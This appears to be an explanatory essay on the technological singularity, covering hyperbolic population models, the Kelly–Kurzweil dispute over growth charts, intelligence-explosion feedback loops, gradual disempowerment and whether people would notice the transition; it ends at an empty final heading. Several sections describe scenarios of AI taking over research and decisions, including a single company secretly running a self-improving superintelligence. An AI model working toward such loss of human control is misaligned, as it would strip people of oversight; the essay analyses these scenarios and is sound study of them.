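World population is the best-known example of hyperbolic growth, though it stopped following the curve in time to avoid disaster. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a formula that predicted an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, reports that the exact day was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the formula had a margin of error of five and a half years. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) puts the actual population at about 8.3 billion.

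The formula put world population at roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left until the fatal date, when it would become infinite. The economist Michael Kremer later modelled a plausible reason for it to work. More people have more ideas, and better ideas let the land support more people, so the growth rate rises with population. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. By 2016 it gave 18 billion, more than twice the actual population.

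In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) tested whether population growth was hyperbolic by plotting 1 divided by population against time. On this plot, a hyperbola becomes a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity. The data from 1700 to 2000 follow a line that would reach zero in 2030, but later data bend away from it. Data from before 1700 fit a slower curve, so the hyperbola described only three centuries, not the whole of history as von Foerster had supposed.

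Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a population peak of 8.23 billion in 2030. TechSpot's figure is already higher, though Yakovenko used World Bank data, which are slightly lower than the United Nations' numbers.

The percentage growth rate gave an earlier sign that population growth was departing from a hyperbola. On a hyperbola this rate must keep rising, but Johansen and Sornette note in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that it peaked in 1970. They still fitted a singularity at 2052, give or take ten years, and took the early peak to mean that the change to a new regime had begun.

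Growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, which von Foerster hadn't allowed for, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs. But something would have stopped the growth anyway. If the first doubling takes 25 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the seventh takes less than five months, which is shorter than a pregnancy. Pregnancy doesn't limit machines, but people or robots still have to build the factories that make them. Materials are also limited, even for a civilisation that expands into space. Since nothing travels faster than light, the volume it can reach grows at most with the cube of time, which in the long run is much slower than exponential growth.

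A hyperbola may also be only an approximation. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's curve from a more general equation by assuming that population has little effect on productivity. That assumption fails close to the singularity, because the population the formula predicts there is enormous.

Sandberg doesn't think this makes such models worthless. Theories of gravity also contain infinities, which physicists take as signs of where a theory stops applying. An infinity in a growth model may similarly show when some other process will take over, but the formula doesn't identify that process. For population, it was a fall in birth rates, so growth slowed before it reached the mathematical singularity.

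### Kelly's argument about charts

In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006, reposted on his website, The Technium, in 2026), Kevin Kelly argued that a singularity seems close whenever people look for one. He starts with exponential growth, which on ordinary axes looks flat for most of the chart and then shoots up near the right-hand edge. If you extend the chart by ten years and rescale it, the part that looked vertical becomes flat, and the curve shoots up near the new edge instead. It always reaches a tenth of the chart's height about 3.3 doublings before the end. Kelly is right that the curve looks vertical near the edge only because the chart stops there.

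His other target is Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity", which shows milestones in the history of life and technology. The horizontal axis gives the time before the present, and the vertical axis gives the time until the next milestone. Both scales are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies or divides the value by the same amount. The milestones lie close to a straight line. The chart left out the most recent thirty years, and when the journalist Kevin Drum extended the line, the singularity seemed to be happening already. Kelly adds that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and found that the singularity was due then. (Franklin had died in 1790, but anyone with an interest in inventions would do.)

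Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a semi-log graph, where time has an ordinary scale. Kelly mistakenly says this of a log-log graph, where both scales are logarithmic. A straight line on a log-log graph means that one quantity is proportional to a power of the other. In Kurzweil's chart, the gap between milestones shrinks roughly in proportion to the time left before the present, so their frequency follows a hyperbola with a definite end date. Kurzweil set that date by measuring time back from the present.

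The difference affects the Franklin example. Suppose the real milestones came in 1200 BC and in AD 400, 1200, 1600 and 1800. The gaps are 1,600, 800, 400 and 200 years, each half as long as the one before. Someone in 1800 who continued the pattern would expect infinitely many milestones by 2000. On a log-log chart measured back from 1800, the points would not form a straight line. An accurate list of milestones that follow a hyperbola points to the same date no matter when someone draws the chart.

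But people in different periods don't use the same list of milestones. A chart-maker in 1800 would have included the lightning rod and the hot-air balloon, which few people would now rank with the origin of language. Sandberg points out that we have more information about recent events, that they seem more dramatic, and that it is easy to choose milestones that fit one's expectations. Whenever a chart is made, these biases crowd its milestones towards the present. Kelly's conclusion about Kurzweil's chart is therefore probably right, but because of how people choose milestones, not because of the mathematics of exponential growth.

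A log-log chart is a poor way to find the date of a singularity, because its maker has to choose a date before plotting. Johansen and Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 for world population, and Yakovenko points out that all three gave results close to a simple hyperbola. His own method plots time on an ordinary scale, so the date can be read off the chart rather than chosen in advance.

### Kurzweil's event horizon

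Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, calls Drum's extension of the chart "utterly invalid". On a logarithmic time axis, each step towards the present covers a smaller stretch of time, and no number of steps reaches it. Extending the line to one hour before the present would imply another world-changing event within the hour. Kurzweil accepts extending a straight line only when the time axis is linear, and only if new technologies can keep the growth going. He writes that his milestone chart shows only that change has accelerated, which is a sensible reading but doesn't justify calling the chart a countdown.

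He also denies that the singularity involves anything infinite. The metaphor refers to a black hole's event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. Density is infinite, in theory, only at the centre. The correction is fair, because Kelly had described the boundary but called it the singularity. Kurzweil had taken the same view in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which defines the Singularity as "a future period" of extremely rapid change. He writes that growth rates will stay finite, though they will look almost vertical to people with unenhanced minds.

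This answers the objection that nothing real grows to infinity. However, the event horizon is a poor description of how far ahead we can see. It surrounds a black hole at a definite distance, whereas the limit of prediction moves as time passes, like the horizon at sea, which recedes as a ship approaches. A forecaster in 1950 could foresee very little about 2000, but one in 1995 could foresee a good deal.

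Kurzweil also says that seeing past the horizon is difficult but not impossible, and he predicts that by 2100 the non-biological part of our intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than an unaided human mind. If forecasts like that are possible, the Singularity is only unusually hard to forecast.

The metaphor works better for a point of no return. An astronaut falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special while crossing the event horizon, but could never get out. Butler described something similar in 1863. He imagined that people would discover their dependence on machines only when they tried to destroy the machines. Kurzweil doesn't use this part of the comparison, and agrees with Kelly that the singularity is not a discrete event.

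He concedes that an exponential curve "looks the same everywhere", which is hard to reconcile with his claim in *The Six Epochs* that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes explosive. His best reply is that the same proportional growth can have very different consequences at different points on the curve. When an early version of the internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Growth from 10 million to 80 million was also eightfold, but it changed the lives of ordinary people.

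The important point on such a curve depends on something outside the curve. Kurzweil gives the example of lily pads that double every few days. In seven doublings they spread from less than 1% of a lake to all of it, and the owner comes home to find the fish dead. That day can't be worked out from the growth formula alone, because it also depends on the size of the lake.

The natural comparison for machine intelligence is human ability. In Sandberg's simplest model, human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. In that model, machines overtake people at a definite time even though their progress never accelerates.

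## The forms the transition could take

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. It could last days or decades, and it could happen inside one company or across the whole economy. A transition could also happen without a takeoff, if people handed their decisions to only moderately capable machines or grew dependent on them over many generations.

### A fast takeoff inside one project

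In the fastest version, one research group trains an AI that can do AI research as well as the group's own staff, then runs a huge number of copies on a great many computers, which sets off Good's feedback loop. Believers in this version expect it to take a year at most, and perhaps only days.

*From AGI to Superintelligence*, a 2024 essay in the *Situational Awareness* series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, estimated that the computers available in 2027 could run AI systems that do as much thinking as perhaps 100 million human researchers working day and night. The estimate, which covers the amount of thinking but not its quality, counts a person's thinking as about 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, the AI systems would produce 14 trillion tokens a day, nearly as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3.

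Outsiders would see very little at first, because improving software doesn't require new buildings. They would probably learn of the takeoff when the group released a product or someone disclosed it.

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated online whether an AI could improve itself this quickly, or "foom". Yudkowsky thought that one AI might get far ahead of all others. Hanson expected useful ideas to spread between projects through trade and imitation, so that the whole industry would advance together. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky later identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

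For a long time, the case for high returns consisted mostly of stories. According to *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad reviewed the examples Nick Bostrom gave in 2014 and found that many describe AI improving rapidly without giving evidence that it will. Others, such as the suggestion that a single software insight might set off an intelligence explosion, restate the conclusion.

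### Software, chips and factories

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods, so the same chips can run more or better AI. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, along with the mines and power stations that supply them.

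Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the condition under which the software loop sustains itself. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, C the computing power available for research, and L the amount of research labour that AI supplies. More efficient software gets more labour out of the same computers, so L = CA. A standard economic model of research then gives

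dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher, and λ, which is at most 1, falls if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The parameter β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of chips, growth runs away if the exponent of A is greater than 1. This requires λ to be greater than β, so doubling the research effort has to more than double the efficiency it yields.

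Suppose λ is 0.8. If β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.3 and efficiency grows faster than exponentially. If β is 1, the exponent is 0.8 and efficiency grows roughly as the fifth power of time. That would look dramatic for a while, but any exponential growth would eventually overtake it.

The equation leaves out the generation time, which is how long it takes to design, train and test a new AI. If each generation takes three months, there are only four in a year, and four finite improvements can't add up to infinity, however large they are. Ord shows that a singularity requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero. If the first generation took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into two years. But if no generation could take less than a month, the halving would stop after the fourth. If each new AI were then twice as capable as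 the last, capability would grow only exponentially, though still by a factor of about 4,000 a year.

The chip-technology loop must meet the same sort of condition, with computation per dollar in place of software efficiency. It starts more slowly because each new design takes months to manufacture. The two loops also reinforce each other. In the example where software alone fizzled out, C was fixed. If better chips made C grow even in proportion to the square root of A, the exponent would rise from 0.8 to 1.2 and the combined loop would run away.

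The chip-production loop can sustain itself without new ideas if machines can do all the work in the supply chain, including building more machines, and can build them faster than they wear out. The number of machines would then double at regular intervals, and growth would accelerate only if better technology kept shortening the interval. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, while an explosion that used all three loops would involve many countries and industries. Outsiders could hardly miss an explosion that used all three, since it would cover large areas of land with factories.

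The futurist Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) makes the best-developed objection. He calculates that, on current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarises Naam's reasons. AI can automate only short pieces of AI research, and each gain in capability speeds up research by less than the one before. Keeping up the pace therefore takes exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also saw no sign in September that progress was accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas did see acceleration, but found that each unit of progress had cost more than the last and concluded that ideas were probably getting harder to find.

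Naam's claim about acceleration was contradicted in less than six weeks. The evaluation group METR spent months investigating Anthropic from the inside and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

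A doubling of speed is compatible with Naam's main argument. When β is greater than λ, automation still gives research a large boost, but progress then slows as ideas run short. It would take several more rounds of the loop to tell a boost from an explosion. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, expects an explosion because AI can check its results in AI research much as it can in mathematics. The comparison is good for small experiments but weaker for ideas that researchers can test only by training a very large model, which takes far longer than checking a proof.

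Few outsiders can judge the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Even the researchers who saw all of it were very uncertain how to interpret it.

### A takeoff spread over many firms

In a slower takeoff, many firms improve AI at once, and each improvement affects the whole economy. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measures this by how quickly world output doubles. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expects output to double within four years before it ever doubles within one. Doubling now takes about 25 years. Growth would therefore rise from about 3% a year to 19% before it reached 100%, so even a "slow" takeoff would bring faster growth than any large economy has ever sustained for long.

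Christiano's main reason is that anyone who can build a remarkable machine could probably have built a slightly less remarkable one a year earlier. The earlier one would already be valuable, so many impressive machines should appear before one that changes everything.

Slow adoption would also spread the change out. Tom Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that general superintelligence need not arrive soon after AI research is automated, because it would have to learn from slow deployment in the real world. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan draws a similar lesson from programming. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need programmers and release software only moderately faster. He expects people to remain the bottleneck because they will keep the jobs that nobody can specify precisely enough to delegate. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Lossy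 self-improvement*, thinks such friction will make progress closer to linear than exponential. He also sees two or perhaps three laboratories forming an oligopoly at the frontier, so most of the "many firms" might be customers of those laboratories.

Christiano's forecast could fail if AI's abilities improved faster than the economy adopted them. In 2023 AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem, while world output grew by far less than 19% a year. Mathematics is a special case, but it shows that AI can go from useless to superhuman at something important without first transforming the economy. If the same happened in AI research, economic growth would not speed up beforehand.

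Smith doubts that the speed of the transition deserves so much attention. In his introduction to Naam's post, he writes that the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not there is an explosion in 2027. He may be right about where AI ends up, but speed determines how long people have to notice and respond. Ord points out that large jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. Such jumps would also widen the gap between a leading company and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

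### A new growth mode

Robin Hanson divides economic growth into three stages, which he calls modes. They suggest a sudden acceleration, and this inference does not depend on any theory of how AI improves. The table gives rounded doubling times, using the actual twentieth-century pace for industry.

| Mode | Doubling time | Compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 250,000 years | |
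| Farming | 900 years | About 280 times faster |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times faster |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | Three weeks to three months | 60 to 280 times faster |

The bottom row is calculated by simple division. Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998) was more cautious, giving a range of one month to four years for the doubling time and placing the change within about 50 years. His later paper predicted a doubling time of weeks. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* quotes that paper's claim that a dramatic change within a century is "hard to escape" if the pattern continues.

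The timing is based on the same figures. Hunting lasted about eight doublings and farming about eleven. Industry had been through about seven by 1998. At 15 years per doubling, it would complete its tenth in the 2040s.

Everybody would take part in a new growth mode and notice it. If output doubled every three months, the economy would be 16 times as large after a year. The start could be gentle or abrupt. In Hanson's model, the change from hunting to farming was sharp because farming displaced hunting, while the change to industry was smoother because industry worked alongside farming.

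The pattern rests on only two earlier transitions, and the figures for ancient output are mostly guesswork. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had modelled the same history wrote that "the data are so bad" that elaborate mathematics may reveal no more than verbal argument. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory* fits the history without separate modes, on the principle that the economy has doubled faster as it has grown.

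Recent growth also counts against the model, though a new mode could still begin. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson thought that the industrial mode was still speeding up and would eventually double output about every six years. Instead, growth has slowed. By Coefficient Giving's figures, world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society without any single transformative advance in AI. The paper argues that economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so people can bargain, strike or refuse. As AI takes over these roles, refusal does less and less harm to the firm or the state.

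Competition drives the process. A firm that lets AI set its prices within seconds will beat one that waits for a manager. A government that collects most of its revenue from a few AI companies has less reason to please voters than one that depends on income tax. These changes reinforce one another, since companies that no longer employ many people can still lobby for laws that suit them. This could happen without any person or AI system intending it. It would probably take decades, and at every stage outsiders would see ordinary decisions to save money or time. Parliaments and boards of directors might keep meeting and approving proposals they understood less and less.

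The obvious reply is that people would still vote and own the machines, so they could reverse course whenever they disliked the results, and AI that worked as intended could even warn them. Kulveit and colleagues think prevention would require international coordination and major changes to society, because no firm or country can easily hold back while its competitors continue. The reply is stronger against the final step of their argument. If AI reliably follows its owners' instructions, power passes to the owners, who are people. That could be a disaster for everyone else, but it would not be a transition to artificial intelligence.

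*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques two such scenarios and identifies an assumption they share with others of their kind, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. A real society might not stay calm for that long. Mass unemployment or a catastrophic mistake by an AI-run agency would give people a reason and an opportunity to take back control, and the outcome would then depend on a struggle that everyone could see.

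### Emulated brains

A whole-brain emulation is a scanned brain running as software. To make one, researchers would preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices, photograph these with electron microscopes, trace every neuron and connection, and simulate how the cells affect one another. A good enough simulation would have the original person's memories and skills.

Brain emulation would take decades of slow research, and then change would come very fast. Once one emulation worked, its owner could copy it as easily as any other program and run the copies faster than a living brain. Hanson proposed in *The Age of Em* (2016) that emulations could start his next growth mode, with copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people doing most of the work and the economy doubling every month or so. Outsiders would find out early because the first emulated person could speak to the press.

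But a wiring diagram is not enough to simulate a brain. Biologists published a map of the roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, but for decades nobody could turn it into a simulation that behaved like a worm, partly because the map doesn't show how strong the connections are. In 2024 researchers completed a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and a human brain has about 600,000 times as many.

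The more serious problem is that emulation is developing more slowly than other kinds of AI. AI companies reached superhuman mathematics without scanning brains, so any emulations will probably arrive when other machines already do much of the thinking. Those machines might well be what makes emulation possible.

### People and machines as a single organism

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry developed a theory of major evolutionary transitions. In many of these, things that once reproduced separately came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Mitochondria, which supply energy to our cells, descend from free-living bacteria that began living inside another cell around two billion years ago. They lost most of their genes, many of them to the host, and now neither can survive without the other. Single cells joined to form animals in a comparable way, as did solitary insects to form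 colonies.

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has asked whether humans and AI could form a new individual of this kind. For natural selection to act on the combination, human-AI pairs would have to vary, pass on their differences together, and succeed or fail as a unit. If children inherited the AI that had advised their parents, and some of these AIs led to larger families than others, the successful pairings would spread. Over many generations, people might lose abilities that the AI supplied, as the captive bacteria lost genes.

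A severe difficulty for this idea is that people and AI currently reproduce separately. A company can replace the AI of a hundred million customers overnight, regardless of how many children they have, and next-door neighbours often use the same model. That leaves hardly any inherited differences for selection to work on. Selection is also far too slow, since ten human generations take about 250 years and engineers now replace their models several times a year. People may well become unable to live without AI, but commerce and habit would cause this long before evolution could, and people would notice their dependence mainly when the machines broke down.

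### A society of minds

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, also start from the major transitions, but they expect a society to emerge rather than an organism. They reject the idea of one enormous mind improving itself, and they think each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way of combining minds. Primate intelligence grew with group size, and language let knowledge accumulate across generations. Writing and bureaucracy then produced institutions that could do more than their members understood, such as the Sumerian accounting system, whose scribes recorded grain without understanding what the system did for the economy.

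Evans and colleagues' evidence from AI comes from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, this reasoning often reads like a discussion between people with different points of view who question and correct one another. When the researchers strengthened this conversational pattern, accuracy on hard problems improved. Models rewarded only for correct answers also increasingly reasoned this way.

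In Evans and colleagues' view, the next intelligence explosion would involve eight billion people and hundreds of billions of AI agents, later trillions, in constantly changing teams. One person might direct many agents in the morning and share a single agent with thousands of others in the afternoon. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, divide the work among the copies and merge the results. Power would depend heavily on institutions, so they want equivalents of courts and auditors for AI, with some systems checking others. They believe this explosion has already begun.

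Such a society may be less plural than its number of agents suggests. Human groups are clever largely because their members know different things, whereas a million copies of one model have had the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. Narayanan warns that research ideas become more alike when everyone uses the same AI. According to Smith, Naam has also argued that swarms of agents are less effective than many people believe. A debate inside one company's model is also still under that company's control. A fast takeoff could therefore still happen inside a single project, even if its agents talk to each other a great deal.

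Evans and colleagues are more convincing on whether the change would be visible. A city doesn't become cleverer than its inhabitants at any particular moment, and a society of people and agents might not either. Trillions of agents would mean hundreds for every person, and most conversation would take place with no human listening.

### How visible each form would be

A transition is easiest to see when it changes things that people already watch, such as wages and buildings. A company can keep a superintelligence secret only temporarily, because using or selling it eventually reveals it. A transition that arrives as a series of ordinary conveniences may be hard to recognise even after it is complete, so it comes last in the ranking.

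| Rank | Form | Likely speed | Who takes part | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New growth mode | Output doubles in weeks or months | Everyone | Incomes and cities transformed within a year |
| 2 | Chip-production loop | Years at first, then faster | Many industries and countries | Robots building factories, mines and power stations |
| 3 | Brain emulation | Decades of research, then very fast | Laboratories and the people they scan | Known individuals living as software |
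| 4 | Takeoff across many firms | Several years | AI companies and their customers | Rapidly improving products and faster growth |
| 5 | Chip-technology loop | Months to years | Chip designers and manufacturers | Better chips at shorter intervals |
| 6 | Society of people and agents | Years to decades | Billions of people and far more agents | Agents everywhere, but no clear turning point |
| 7 | Software loop inside one project | Days to a year | One company | Almost nothing until a release or a leak |
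| 8 | Merger into one organism | Many generations | AI developers and nearly everyone else | Dependence, mostly when something fails |
| 9 | Gradual disempowerment | Decades | Everyone | The same elections, offices and laws as before |

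## Why people living through it might not recognise it

Kevin Kelly thinks that people could not recognise a transition while living through it, whatever form it took. He called this the most important of his objections to the singularity in the 2006 essay that he reposted on The Technium in 2026, and it doesn't depend on what he says there about charts. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A transition creates a new level of organisation, as many neurons together create a mind.
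2. Only an observer at the new level can perceive that level.
3. The path there is continuous, so people on it never experience a break.
4. People therefore recognise the transition only afterwards, looking back from the new level.

Kelly expected life to go on seeming ordinary for the next hundred years. Change would speed up, which would hide a more important change in "the rules of the game". People would slowly realise that they could now see something that had been there for a while.

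### Neurons, campfires and dreams

Kelly imagines the growth of a mind from the viewpoint of a neuron. More neurons gather gradually, and the neuron never notices that a mind has appeared. But a neuron fails to notice because it can't form beliefs about anything, not because the mind exists at a higher level. People can learn about the larger things they belong to. A shopper can't see inflation in a single purchase, but statisticians collect prices from thousands of shops and publish the rate every month. Kelly does something similar when he describes the global culture he lives in and predicts its next level.

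He could rightly reply that detecting a new level is not the same as understanding it, but recognition requires only detection. A dog can tell that its family is moving house without understanding how houses are bought.

Kelly's next example is a joke about cavemen 100,000 years ago. One announces that they are talking, with words, and the others ask what he means by "talking". Kelly says this could never have happened, because the path to language was imperceptible to the people who acquired it. He is probably right about language, which people needed before they could discuss what was happening to them. But people can discuss the arrival of a superintelligence without being one. They also have the idea in advance this time, and have already argued for 160 years about when it would arrive.

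*Book Notes* (2012), a reader's notes on Kelly's later book *What Technology Wants*, makes the more modest claim that language was the first singularity for humans, and that people who lived before it could not have imagined life afterwards. That may well be true, but people can notice a change when it comes even if they could not have imagined it beforehand.

The technology investor Esther Dyson suggested to Kelly that waking up is an everyday experience close to the singularity. Dreamers generally don't know that they could wake, and understand what happened only when they look back, but some do know while they are still asleep. *The new science of sleep* explains that the dreaming stage of sleep paralyses most muscles but not those that move the eyes, so sleepers can signal to researchers with eye movements agreed beforehand. In one experiment, sleepers in a brain scanner signalled that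 they knew they were dreaming, then signalled before clenching each hand in the dream, and the scans supported their reports.

*Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep* describes how researchers communicated with people while they were dreaming, partly because the reports people give after waking are often distorted or fragmentary. This is a problem for Kelly, who relies on hindsight to give the clear view. Dyson's comparison supports a weaker conclusion, that most dreamers don't realise they are dreaming but a few can learn to.

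### Continuous change and hindsight

Kelly's premise that the path is continuous is the most plausible of the three, and even Kurzweil accepts it. But people can still notice smooth change. Parents who can't see a child grow from one day to the next can see the growth clearly in pencil marks on a door frame.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, applies the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. Such a process does not start at "8:52am on a Tuesday", but he thinks it is still useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun, when people are less and less involved and each advance brings the next one sooner.

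The Australian writer Mark Pesce believes he can already see the transition happening. In *Peri-Singular*, Pesce (2026) recalls wondering what a change in the blink of an eye would look like to the people in it. At a dinner some years after Vernor Vinge's 1993 paper, Vinge roared at him, "You're a GRADUALIST!" Mass extinctions that seem instantaneous in the geological record took thousands of years or more, and Pesce expects a singularity to seem sudden only from a distance. If he is right that one is under way, at least some people can perceive it, contrary to Kelly's claim.

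Hindsight helps people judge what was important. Scientific American describes a study of two million cables that the US State Department sent between 1973 and 1979. The social scientist Duncan Watts, the historian Matthew Connelly and their colleagues scored how important each cable had seemed at the time, using details such as its urgency and secrecy. They checked which cables historians had chosen, decades later, for a collection of the most important documents. The highest-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely to be in the collection than the lowest-scoring ones.

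Historians chose only about one cable in a thousand, so four percentage points is 40 times the average chance of being chosen. The diplomats were far better than chance at spotting what would matter, but they also marked a great many cables as important that historians later left out.

Kelly's strong claim is also very hard to test. His theory fits a transition that nobody notices, and if people announce one, he can say they have fallen for an illusion, or have noticed the speed but missed the change in the rules. He writes in his 2026 preface that the singularity will always seem about to happen, even if the shift has already taken place. To make the theory testable, he would have to say beforehand what the new level is and what would count as seeing it.

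People can know that something very large is happening and still be unable to say when it became irreversible, or which of many changes will matter most. Long Now (2014) reports a talk in which Kelly said the singularity will never occur "as an event". People could still recognise it as a process, unless something more specific prevented them.

### No concept, or the wrong one

People may overlook a change because they don't know what to look for, like the cavemen who had no concept of language. Kelly thinks this has happened with technology as a whole. In the 2014 talk, he described a worldwide machine that hardly anyone thought of as a single thing, although by his estimate it had a quintillion transistors and 55 trillion links and used three-quarters of humanity's energy.

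With AI, people are more likely to have the wrong idea of what the change would look like than to have no idea at all. Someone who expects a single enormous mind, or robots marching down the street, could miss the change if it came as billions of ordinary programs doing most of society's thinking.

### Whether general intelligence has already arrived

A vague threshold can also prevent recognition, since people may agree about what a machine can do and still disagree about whether that crosses the threshold. For example, when Chen, Belkin and colleagues asked *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* in Nature in February 2026, they answered yes.

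Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, where all four of them work, summarises their case. General intelligence requires competence in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth in each. It doesn't require a human way of thinking, or perfection, since no person knows everything. It doesn't require an able body either, as the physicist Stephen Hawking showed.

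Chen and colleagues describe three levels of evidence for general intelligence, and they say AI has reached the first two. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In a test reported in March 2025, people judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did actual humans. The middle level includes gold-medal performance in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't think general intelligence requires, since very few people make such discoveries.

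Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that this changes the meaning of the term. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, used to mean flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. Good test results don't establish such competence, especially when companies train their models for the tests. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers.

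Part of their reply is already out of date. They argued that AI had solved open mathematical problems mainly by recombining known techniques, but in October Dana Moshkovitz found a completely new construction in the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Their point about misplaced confidence still holds, because being brilliant at mathematics doesn't guarantee good judgment about newspapers.

In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) proposes a much stricter test. He argues that we know how language models work, because engineers built them to predict the next piece of text, and that this mechanism explains their behaviour without assuming intelligence. Only behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain would be evidence of AGI. It is hard to see how any machine could pass, because every machine works by some mechanism. By the same test, people would presumably stop counting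 as intelligent if neuroscientists ever fully explained the brain.

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the functionalism behind the claim in Nature. Functionalism is the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. Someone who rejects it could watch machines take over all of a society's decisions and still deny that any artificial intelligence had arrived.

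People who define AGI differently would give very different dates for its arrival, or no date at all. Their disagreement would matter less if they asked what share of research and decisions machines were responsible for, because that can be roughly estimated without a definition of general intelligence.

### The AI effect

People often stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. Enthusiasts complain that this habit, known as the AI effect, changes the standard after machines have met it. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, partly defends the habit. He argues that nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires, so the impressive tasks that machines manage first will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated.

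Yudkowsky uses chess as an example. Some people once thought that a machine would need something close to general intelligence to become world champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with methods that were of little use for anything else, so it was reasonable to conclude that chess had been easier than it looked. AlphaGo, which beat the best players of the board game Go, used more general methods, and Yudkowsky took it more seriously.

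One way to tell a fair revision from an excuse is to check whether the machine can do the other things people expected to come with the ability. Deep Blue couldn't do any of them. The model behind the Riemann proof was general-purpose, so it would be much harder to argue that mathematics takes only a narrow skill after all.

Pride may also play a part. Pesce quotes a 1948 paper in which Alan Turing described an "unwillingness to admit the possibility that mankind can have any rivals" in intellect. Turing thought this was as common among intellectuals as among anyone else, since they had more to lose.

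Stanford's business school reports that the psychologists Benoît Monin and Santoro found a related effect in experiments. About 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable abilities of trees, then rated how essential 20 attributes were to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes that machines seem to lack, such as personality, morality and relationships.

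The experiment measured ideas about human nature rather than intelligence, and only after a single article. Still, it suggests how people might live through a transition without minding much. If thinking seems less essential to being human each time machines get better at it, people may feel they have given up nothing important.

### Habituation, secrecy and slow spread

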